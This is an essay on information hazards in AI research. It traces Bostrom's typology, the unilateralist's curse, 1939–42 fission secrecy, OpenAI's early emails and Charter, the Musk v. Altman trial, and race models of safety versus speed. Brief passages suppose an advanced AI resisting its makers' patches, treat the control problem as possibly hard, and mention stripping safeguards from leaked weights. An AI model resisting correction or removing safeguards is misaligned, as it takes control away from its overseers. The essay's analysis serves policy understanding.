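# Information hazards in AI research and why AI labs share less as they approach AGI

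## What an information hazard is and what an AI lab can withhold

An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2011, with examples mostly from war, business and science. It applies to AI research because AI labs, the companies and non-profits that develop general-purpose AI models, must decide how much of each result to publish. Several leading labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, though definitions differ. Over the past decade, these labs have shared less and less about how they build their models. Their reasons include misuse by criminals, races between labs, theft and commercial advantage, and Bostrom's terms help to distinguish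 them.

### Bostrom's typology

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) limits the concept to true information, so a false rumour about a medicine falls outside the definition even if it kills people. The definition covers potential as well as actual spread, so a file on a lab's server is already a hazard if somebody might leak it. The paper does not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or compare them with the benefits of sharing, so its list of hazards does not by itself justify secrecy.

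He sorted hazards first by the form in which the information is transmitted. A *data hazard* is specific data that could be used to cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The closest equivalent in AI is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance to remove its safeguards, without understanding how the lab made it.

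An *idea hazard* needs no such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. In AI, the idea could be a single sentence saying that models get much better at mathematics if you reward them in training for correct final answers, and a competent team could work out the rest.

An *attention hazard* arises when information is already public but drawing attention to it causes harm. Someone who wants to do damage must search through a huge number of possible methods, and experts who discuss their worst fears shorten that search. A lab that announces a new filter against questions about one class of pathogen also tells readers which class worries its experts.

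*Template hazards* come from examples that others copy. If a lab succeeds by putting most of its staff behind one enormous training run, its rivals can organise themselves the same way even if the lab publishes nothing about it. A *signalling hazard* arises when an action reveals something about the person or group behind it. If a lab's researchers abruptly stop publishing on a technique, outsiders may guess that it works.

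Bostrom also sorts information hazards by their effect. An *enemy hazard* is the risk that an adversary grows stronger by obtaining information, as when a hostile state copies a lab's model for use in cyberattacks. A *competitiveness hazard* is the risk of losing ground to a rival, who need not be hostile. His example is losing a job to an applicant who knew more. In AI, a second lab might read the first lab's paper and build a better product. He treated the *intellectual property hazard*, in which one firm obtains another's property, as a special case of the competitiveness hazard. For an AI lab, that property is often an algorithmic secret, an unpublished method of building or training models that improves the result or lowers its cost. An engineer who remembers such a method can take it to a new employer.

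Bostrom also noted that discoveries leak from the side that is ahead in military technology, and that they may leak faster as its lead grows. If they do, faster research brings both sides to more destructive weapons sooner without lengthening the lead.

Information that is hazardous to one party can benefit another. Bostrom noted that when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the criminal faces an information hazard and the public may be glad of it. Similarly, a leaked training method can be a serious loss to the lab and a gain to everyone who gets cheaper AI as a result. Bostrom used a separate category, the *development hazard*, for progress that gives people dangerous capabilities regardless of who is competing, and he listed advanced AI among the possible cases. A lab that withholds a method may be protecting the public from a development hazard, itself from a competitiveness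 hazard, or both, and outsiders can't tell which from the decision alone.

Bostrom was wary of secrecy because policies that restrict information have often served special interests. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing.

### What a lab can disclose

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse as labels, because a lab has many different things to publish.

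| What the lab can disclose | What an outsider gains | Kind of openness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The working model, to run and alter | Methods |
| Code | The programs that train or run the model | Methods |
| Architecture and training technique | The recipe | Methods |
| Training data | The material the model learned from | Methods |
| Compute | The amount of computing the training took, and so a guide to its cost | Methods, with a clue to capabilities |
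| Capabilities | What the model can do and how fast the lab is progressing | Capabilities |
| Safety findings | Safety techniques, test results, known failures | Safety |
| Incidents | What went wrong in testing or use | Safety, often capabilities too |

Openness about methods means publishing how a model was made. Weights fit this heading only loosely, since they are the result of those methods. A lab can release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, without releasing its training data, so users can run the model but could not rebuild it. Openness about capabilities means publishing what a model can do and how quickly the lab is advancing. Openness about safety covers protective techniques, test results, accidents and known weaknesses.

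The kinds of information a lab can withhold overlap. If a lab reports that its model broke into a computer during a test, it discloses both a safety incident and a capability. A detailed account of how testers got around a safeguard is useful both to other safety teams and to anyone who wants to get around it.

### What a rival learns from "this is possible"

Stating that a model can do something can be hazardous even if the statement contains no instructions. Bostrom pointed out that merely showing something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will try to replicate it and succeed.

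Announcing that an approach works, even without giving details, can persuade other labs to pursue it. Suppose a lab could spend $100 million on an approach that would be worth $300 million if it worked, and its researchers put the chance of success at 20 per cent. The expected return is $60 million, so the lab doesn't fund the project. Then a competitor announces that its own version works. If the researchers now put the chance at 80 per cent, the expected return is $240 million and the project goes ahead. The announcement also helps during the work, because people who know that a solution exists will carry on after failures that would otherwise have stopped them.

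In "The Communist Bomb" (1995), a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote that the Soviet scientists had the advantage of knowing that the bomb would work. They also had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, so it is hard to say how much knowing that the bomb would work helped by itself.

Hiding a result can have a similar effect. Bostrom warned that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it.

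### The unilateralist's curse

Withholding a result achieves little if other labs have it too, since any of them could publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous finding. Each person judges independently whether the step would do good, and only one needs to decide that it would, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic.

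If each of *N* agents independently has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If five labs each have a 10 per cent chance of releasing something harmful, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases it. With ten labs that chance rises to about 65 per cent, even though each lab's own chance is still 10 per cent.

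Bostrom and colleagues derived *p* from a simple model of error. Each agent's estimate equals the true value of the step plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16 per cent chance of seeing a benefit. With four agents, the chance that at least one releases by mistake is about half. Everyone in the model acts for the common good, so the curse can arise without bias or greed. Labs that stand to profit from a release could do worse.

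The 41 per cent figure assumes that the five labs judge independently, but researchers at different labs read the same papers and talk to one another. If all five labs always reached the same verdict, the chance would be 10 per cent. If their judgements only tend to agree, it is somewhere between 10 and 41 per cent.

As a remedy, the three philosophers proposed a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position become more reluctant to act alone. They can discuss the decision first, though discussing an information hazard may itself spread the information. They can also require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one example, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but two agents should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four agents an estimate above 1. A critic replies in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* that Bostrom and colleagues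 themselves concede that the historical record does not support their principle.

The arithmetic is hard on any pact of silence, because publication takes one defector and secrecy takes everybody.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Physicists tried such a pact just before the Second World War. Weart (1976) reconstructed the story from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*.

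Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried since the mid-1930s about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. When news of uranium fission reached him in New York in January 1939, physicists did not yet know whether a splitting uranium nucleus gives off enough neutrons to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on some restriction. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

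Szilard's circle still hoped to keep secret the number of neutrons per fission, which nobody had yet published. On 31 March his ally Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Researchers would send papers to the journals as usual to secure credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted the plan could work but went along with it.

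Joliot refused, cabling in early April, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now". His colleagues later recalled several motives. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he did not expect everyone to keep to an unprecedented agreement that two refugees seemed to be promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. Copies would probably reach Germany in any case. An American press release had also wrongly claimed that a group in Washington had already announced the same discovery. The US government's account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives only one reason, that Joliot apparently refused because of a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

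The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits it with setting off officially supported research in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union. For the British programme, Bostrom and colleagues instead give the decisive role to Joseph Rotblat, who first vowed to tell nobody about the chain reaction and then confided in colleagues when war broke out. Holloway, speaking to the Atomic Heritage Foundation in *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), traced the British committee on the bomb to a memorandum by Peierls and Otto Frisch. So many physicists were pursuing the same idea that it is difficult to attribute a whole programme to one disclosure.

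A year later, physicists began to keep some results secret, one case at a time. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got an encouragingly low value. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior administrator of the Columbia group, eventually asked him to keep the value secret. At Princeton, Louis Turner held back a paper that predicted the element later named plutonium. Then in June two Berkeley physicists, unaware of the connection with fission, published the first step towards plutonium. Protests followed, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal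 editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had co-discovered spontaneous fission, noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that a secret project existed, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. The journals' silence is an unusually clear example of a signalling hazard because it revealed the secret project, but its effect is uncertain. Peierls doubted that the letter alone would have made a difference, since Soviet spies had obtained the British committee's report that a bomb was feasible. Holloway dates the report's arrival in Moscow to October 1941 and Stalin's order to start a project to 28 September 1942. Open publication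 also helped the Soviets. Two Soviet physicists based their calculations of the amount of uranium in a bomb on a paper that Peierls had published after wondering whether he should.

Historians disagree most about Germany. In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons to serve as a moderator. The German programme turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart argued that publishing the American carbon measurement could have led the Germans to take a different approach and might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

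Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the premise that Bothe's error kept Germany from building a graphite reactor. They recalculated the wartime data in millibarns, a unit for how readily a nucleus captures a neutron. They got 3.2 for pure carbon, 4.1 for the best American graphite and 7.7 for Bothe's sample, which was higher chiefly because of boron impurities. Bothe was wrong about carbon but right that the graphite he had was unsuitable for a reactor. The Americans succeeded after they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had ended in January 1940, and its steelmakers needed all the coke they could get. Park and colleagues think Fermi's 1940 value of 3.0 was "almost certainly" a lucky mistake, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

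Park and colleagues do not discuss Pegram's decision to withhold the number, but their findings make it seem less important. A published value might have led German physicists to look for impurities sooner, but Wilhelm Hanle found the boron anyway, a few months after Bothe's test, and the army still ruled out graphite in February 1942. Publication also could not have given Germany the coke it lacked. However, a Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have provided a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, though the Americans wanted 250 tons for their large-scale experiment.

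Graphite was only one of Germany's problems. Holloway described a fragmented research community whose leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, was still unclear in August 1945 about how much material a bomb required. The writer Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew and hid it; others think he never worked it out, or never tried very hard. When the armaments minister Albert Speer asked him in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer decided the physicists were not serious.

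## 2015 to 2018: The first argument over open AI research

AI researchers published freely in 2015, as physicists had when Szilard tried to bring secrecy to their field. The founders of OpenAI, a new non-profit lab, promised to make AI research even more open. Three weeks after they announced the lab, two of them agreed in private that it would share less as it got closer to building AI.

### The founding promise

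On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that became public through a later lawsuit.

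On 20 November Altman sent Musk a plan for the lab. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk, Altman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. In his reply Musk questioned the corporate structure and did not comment on the release rule. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in December 2024.

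OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December and did not mention the rule. It said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", which still left the lab free to withhold some of it. It also said it would share any patents with the world. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, promising that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

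The founders' main argument for sharing was about power. Musk told Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether an open lab would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs together could stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest. Musk said they had debated the question quite a bit.

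### Alexander's objection

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), posted on Slate Star Codex on 17 December, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted this interview and argued that Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests because he only wants to finish first. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he might get if the best researchers join him. But if he publishes the basic principles of AI while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and run them on a supercomputer, and the most careless person in the world then sets the pace for everybody.

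Alexander's case rests on two assumptions. One is a *hard takeoff*, a sudden jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability. In his illustration, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. He pointed out that evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to humans with nuclear weapons. Once researchers have the basic principles, he suggested, the rest may mostly require more computing power. The comparison with evolution is only suggestive, since engineers do not search for designs the way evolution does.

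He also assumes that the *control problem*, making an AI do what its designers intend, is difficult. If Google's map software directs a driver over a cliff, Google patches the software. An AI more capable than its makers might resist the patch, and tests on a system as intelligent as a cow might reveal little about how a superhuman one would behave.

Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if AI improves slowly and people can control it, because the main question would then be who controls it. He thought the founders had not made a strong enough case for taking the risk that AI improves quickly or that people can't control it. He also hoped that they had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had sketched such a process only in private, four weeks earlier.

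The computer scientist Bill Hibbard disagreed in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which called for overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. On takeoff, he pointed to how much computing the first human-level AI would need. If only large organisations can afford it, published plans are of little use to a careless individual, though a careless organisation could still follow them.

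### "Less open"

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's leaders through Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's competing AI lab DeepMind, who sent Musk a link to it on 2 January 2016. The exchange appears in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints court documents. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous", and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis had a competitive interest in the matter, since OpenAI's founders hoped to get ahead of his employer, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

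Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, replied to Musk. He restated the essay's argument in one conditional sentence, with three premises:

1. AI undergoes a hard takeoff.
2. A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one.
3. Someone unscrupulous has access to an overwhelming amount of hardware.

If all three hold, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for that person to build an unsafe AI that then takes off. Sutskever concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came nearer. He took the lab's name as a promise to share the benefits of AI after it was built, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis had written to him.

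The conclusion depends on a hard takeoff. If AI improves gradually instead, the unscrupulous builder still ends up with an unsafe machine, but other people have machines of similar strength and time to respond, which is the situation Altman had described to Levy. The second premise explains why a careless builder would finish sooner, and the third explains how he could use what he read, but neither implies that one unsafe machine would be decisive. The argument also assumes that the unscrupulous builder would not soon discover the science without OpenAI's help.

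However, Sutskever's plan to share less as AI gets nearer would be hard to follow in a hard takeoff, because a lab would need to know how near AI was. Sutskever did not propose a test for when to stop publishing. In Alexander's example, the whole transition takes a month, and the dangerous knowledge is the basic principles that researchers discover before it starts. A lab that published until AI was visibly near might already have revealed those principles.

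Sutskever also gave a reason for staying open in the meantime, writing that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI (2024) quoted his email in a March 2024 blog post, it cut the sentence off before the remark about recruitment, and Fortune (2024) reported the shortened version. The missing words show that OpenAI's early openness served its own interests as well as the public's, though not that Sutskever's worry about safety was insincere.

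Recruitment mattered a great deal to the lab. In February 2016 Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months so that "key talent" would take notice. Sutskever replied that nobody could yet build AI because the key ideas were missing, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people".

By July 2017 he was putting more weight on computing power and wanted OpenAI to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage", which required far more money. The same month Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought this might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, agreed and proposed adding a for-profit business in 2018. They were discussing the lab's structure, not its publications, but the exchange is an early sign of two more reasons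 to withhold methods, the risk of theft and the need to earn a return. In 2015 OpenAI had said it had no need to earn one.

### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

In his email, Sutskever treated openness mostly as a single quality that varied in degree. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question, and he thanked Hassabis, among others, for comments.

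He thought almost any kind of openness was desirable in the short term. Code and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning one person's use doesn't leave less for others, so publishing them spreads the benefits at little cost. He expected the effect of more openness to be small because leading companies already published so much.

Over a longer period, a firm that cannot profit from its ideas may spend less on research. Bostrom thought firms would still have some incentives to do it. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a head start, and a firm can give away software and sell support for it. Publication also attracts talented researchers who want to build a reputation, as Sutskever had noted. Bostrom's best guess was that a single lab's decision to be more open about basic research would speed up progress, and that faster progress would do more good than harm at first. He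 mentioned self-driving vehicles, which could eventually prevent most of the 1.2 million road deaths each year.

In the long term, he worried that sharing algorithms would narrow the gaps between labs. Only computing power and data would then separate competitors, and more of them would get close to the front. If developers needed another six months to build and test a way of controlling an AI that otherwise worked, a lab with a two-year lead could wait, but a lab with a one-month lead would lose first place to someone less careful. The same problem would arise if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more competitors would also make it more likely that at least one would go ahead without safeguards.

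Bostrom's argument is harder to dismiss than Sutskever's because it does not depend on an unscrupulous actor. Even well-meaning labs can end up building unsafe AI if safety work takes time and being first matters enough. Researchers have also modelled this situation mathematically.

Openness about safety techniques avoids most of this. A published way of controlling an AI makes every competitor safer and doesn't necessarily help any of them catch up. Outsiders may also be especially useful in safety work, because a lab finds out quickly if its AI doesn't work but can go on deceiving itself about whether the AI is safe. Bostrom called this kind of openness "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. That condition could rule out publishing much safety research, since safety findings can reveal capabilities too.

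He also favoured openness about goals. A lab that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to win. Labs can build that expectation by stating their aims and backing them with measures such as holding shares in each other's companies. He was less sure that labs should disclose their capabilities. Disclosure can help governments and the public prepare, but in one simple model, knowing how far each lab has got makes the race worse.

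Bostrom also considered a lab that starts open and closes later, as Sutskever had proposed. If advanced AI is far away, results published now would have spread anyway by the time they became dangerous, so early openness does little harm. But he noted that one of the main reasons for openness was to assure people that nobody would monopolise AI, and openness that a lab can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the benefits. Sutskever's plan kept the practical advantages of publishing but weakened the reason for openness that Altman and Musk had given Levy.

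### Openness as a check on power

People outside OpenAI also feared concentrated power. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values, and that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. A lab that alone knows how to build advanced AI could decide who uses it and on what terms, which would be harder if several groups had the knowledge.

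Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely, and he used a simple model to show how secrecy favours large organisations. Suppose an AI requires *k* separate ideas. A lone researcher has probability *p* of finding each one within a given time, and so *p*^*k* of finding them all. A larger group has a higher probability *q* of finding each idea, and so succeeds with probability *q*^*k*. The group's advantage is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k*, which grows with the number of ideas it has to find for itself.

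If one researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding any one idea, a group of ten has about a 65 per cent chance. When everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, the group is therefore about 6.5 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. When each side must find three ideas in secret, the group's chance is about 28 per cent and the lone researcher's is 0.1 per cent, so the group is more than 270 times as likely to succeed.

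But the main obstacle may be paying for computers rather than coming up with ideas. In that case, making algorithms available to everyone shifts influence towards whoever is already rich or powerful, which could mean governments and large companies. Sutskever's 2017 emails suggest that OpenAI was coming to see hardware as decisive. On that view, publishing a method would do little for someone who could not afford to run it.

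Altman's idea that many AIs would keep one another in check has another weakness. Labs that build on the same published design may reproduce the same flaw, so their AIs could fail together. Bostrom added that the existence of many competing humans had done little to protect other hominid species.

Slate Star Codex had gone further and questioned whether concentration was so dangerous. It argued that governments could regulate a company or break it up, and that if an AI could overpower the state before anyone noticed, the world would already be in a hard takeoff. Alexander thought even Google taking over the world would be a much smaller evil than human extinction. The argument about regulation assumes a government that is able and willing to act, and does not address the case where the government itself seizes control. The strength of the overall case depends largely on whether people can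 reliably control advanced AI, because if they can, the owners are the chief danger, and otherwise it matters much less who owns it.

Bostrom's view of openness depended on whose interests count. He judged that a tighter race would be bad on balance for reducing the long-run risk of extinction. Someone who gives priority to people alive today has more reason to favor openness, because those people would gain from faster progress and widely distributed benefits.

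### The Charter and its successor

In its 2018 Charter, which set out the principles behind its work, OpenAI told the public roughly what Sutskever had told Musk. It committed itself to providing public goods that would help society on the way to AGI. "Today this includes publishing most of our AI research", it wrote, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" in the future. It also expected these concerns to increase "the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research".

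Like Bostrom's paper, the clause pairs less openness about methods with more openness about safety. But it is a forecast, and almost any later decision to withhold a method would be consistent with it. OpenAI did not define a threshold and, unlike Altman's plan for board consent, did not specify who would decide. It also did not explain whose security it meant. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and would need substantial resources. Both are competitive reasons to keep methods secret, but the publishing clause mentions neither.

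Eight years later, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The new text does not mention the Charter or commit the company to publishing any research, including safety research. OpenAI left the Charter on its website, so it did not withdraw the publishing clause outright. Altman promised that the company would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he gave no reason for leaving out the clause.

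As in 2015, Altman wanted to prevent a handful of companies from controlling superintelligence, but he now proposed to do it by putting AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" and making key decisions about it democratically. Giving people a product is different from giving them the research behind it, because the company can still change or withdraw the product.

### Musk v. Altman

The meaning of "open" also came up in court. Musk left OpenAI in 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. According to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), he filed the suit in March and took it to federal court a few months later. The suit centred on his $38 million in donations and OpenAI's turn towards profit.

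Musk testified in 2026 that he had wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source nonprofit", according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that there was no record of anyone promising Musk to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In closing arguments, another OpenAI lawyer said that if Musk had really thought AGI required an open-source non-profit, he would have set up xAI as one. That is a fair point about Musk's consistency, but it doesn't show what OpenAI promised. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman said that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate to remove an "open source" mission. Open source had therefore been part of OpenAI's formal mission, even if the company never promised to release everything.

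On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, Fortune (2026) reported. The case ended before jurors could weigh the merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* noted, so the court made no finding about what "open" had meant or whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk said he would appeal.

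The documents are more informative than the verdict. Musk's "Yup" is strong evidence that he knew in January 2016 that OpenAI might stop sharing its science. But the public had not seen that email, and OpenAI described itself differently to the US tax agency that year. According to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the agency that regularly sharing its research with the general public was "central to the mission of OpenAI" and that it would release its software under open-source licences. It also said that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

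## What race models say about sharing results

Sutskever and Bostrom both argued that published research could help a careless competitor catch up. Bostrom had already helped to model this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016), which describes a race to build the first AI in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Openness can change both how far ahead the leader is and whether anyone knows it, and the model, which is simple enough to work through by hand, helps to separate these two effects.

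### The 2013 model

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety slows the team by one unit. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everybody.

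A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds the rival winning. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who builds safe AI, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake only by making up the gap with fewer precautions, so its own safety has to be just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

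(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for the top team.

Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Its safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The leader then publishes a method that lets the follower close half the gap, which cuts the lead to 0.1. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Both teams are worse off, as the leader's expected payoff drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.1.

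Nobody has measured *e* or Δ for a real lab, so the percentages mean little in themselves. The reason safety falls is more important. Neither team is reckless, and both would prefer the safer race, but the leader skips precautions because they would let the other team win.

### Changing the lead

Under the formula, sharing a method does no harm if the leader stays far enough ahead. With *e* at 0.5, a leader that is 1.2 ahead can give away half its lead and still choose complete safety, because a lead of 0.6 is more than enough to keep the follower from competing. Sharing by the follower can reduce the risk. If the follower in the earlier example releases a method that puts the leader another 0.1 ahead, the lead grows to 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 40 per cent.

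Sharing may also reduce enmity between the teams. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" as one way to do this, along with joint projects and common aims. If sharing halves both the leader's lead and the enmity, Δ/*e* stays the same and so does the risk. It's hard to say how often that would happen between companies that compete for the same customers.

Publication can also bring in new competitors. When capabilities are spread evenly over the range, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. In this model, adding teams always increases the danger when information is public.

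### Revealing the lead

A lab that publishes its test results but not its methods leaves Δ as it was, at least in the model, and changes only what the others know about it. (In practice a demonstration may also help rivals, who learn that the thing can be done.) Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

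| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *µ* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A large *µ* means that teams' capabilities can differ by much more than the one unit of speed a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

The paper's abstract states that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, and calls this an information hazard. The results are more mixed. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but in the bottom row of the table it is safer when every team knows everything than when each knows only its own capability, as the body of the paper acknowledges. A lab can't forget what its own models do, so only the last two columns are relevant to its decision about whether to announce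 its results.

The last two columns differ because private and public information lead teams to take big risks under different conditions. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the top two teams take big risks if they are close in capability, however capable they are. As *µ* grows, the chance that two teams are both weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so private information becomes safer.

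### When a small edge decides the race

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, even if the margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. They write about states building a military technology, but keep the same trade-off between safety and speed. If one side's score, after subtracting safety, is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

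1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*)),

where *e* is here the usual mathematical constant (about 2.718), and *m* measures how decisive a small edge is. With an edge of 0.2, the better side wins about 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the smaller of 1 and Δ divided by enmity, so the 2013 formula is a special case.

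They then solved the model for cases where capabilities were unknown, private or public. Ignorance was again at least as safe as private knowledge. Whether public knowledge was safer than private knowledge depended on *m*. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, public knowledge was safer when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher.

Public knowledge has two effects in the model. Sides that discover they are far apart compete less, and sides that discover they are close cut precautions to get ahead. The second effect depends on *m*. If luck plays a large part in who wins, giving up some safety improves a side's chances only slightly, so even evenly matched rivals keep most of their precautions. Private knowledge doesn't reduce the risk in the same way, because the risk comes mostly from weak competitors who don't know whom they are up against, and their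 incentives change more slowly as *m* falls.

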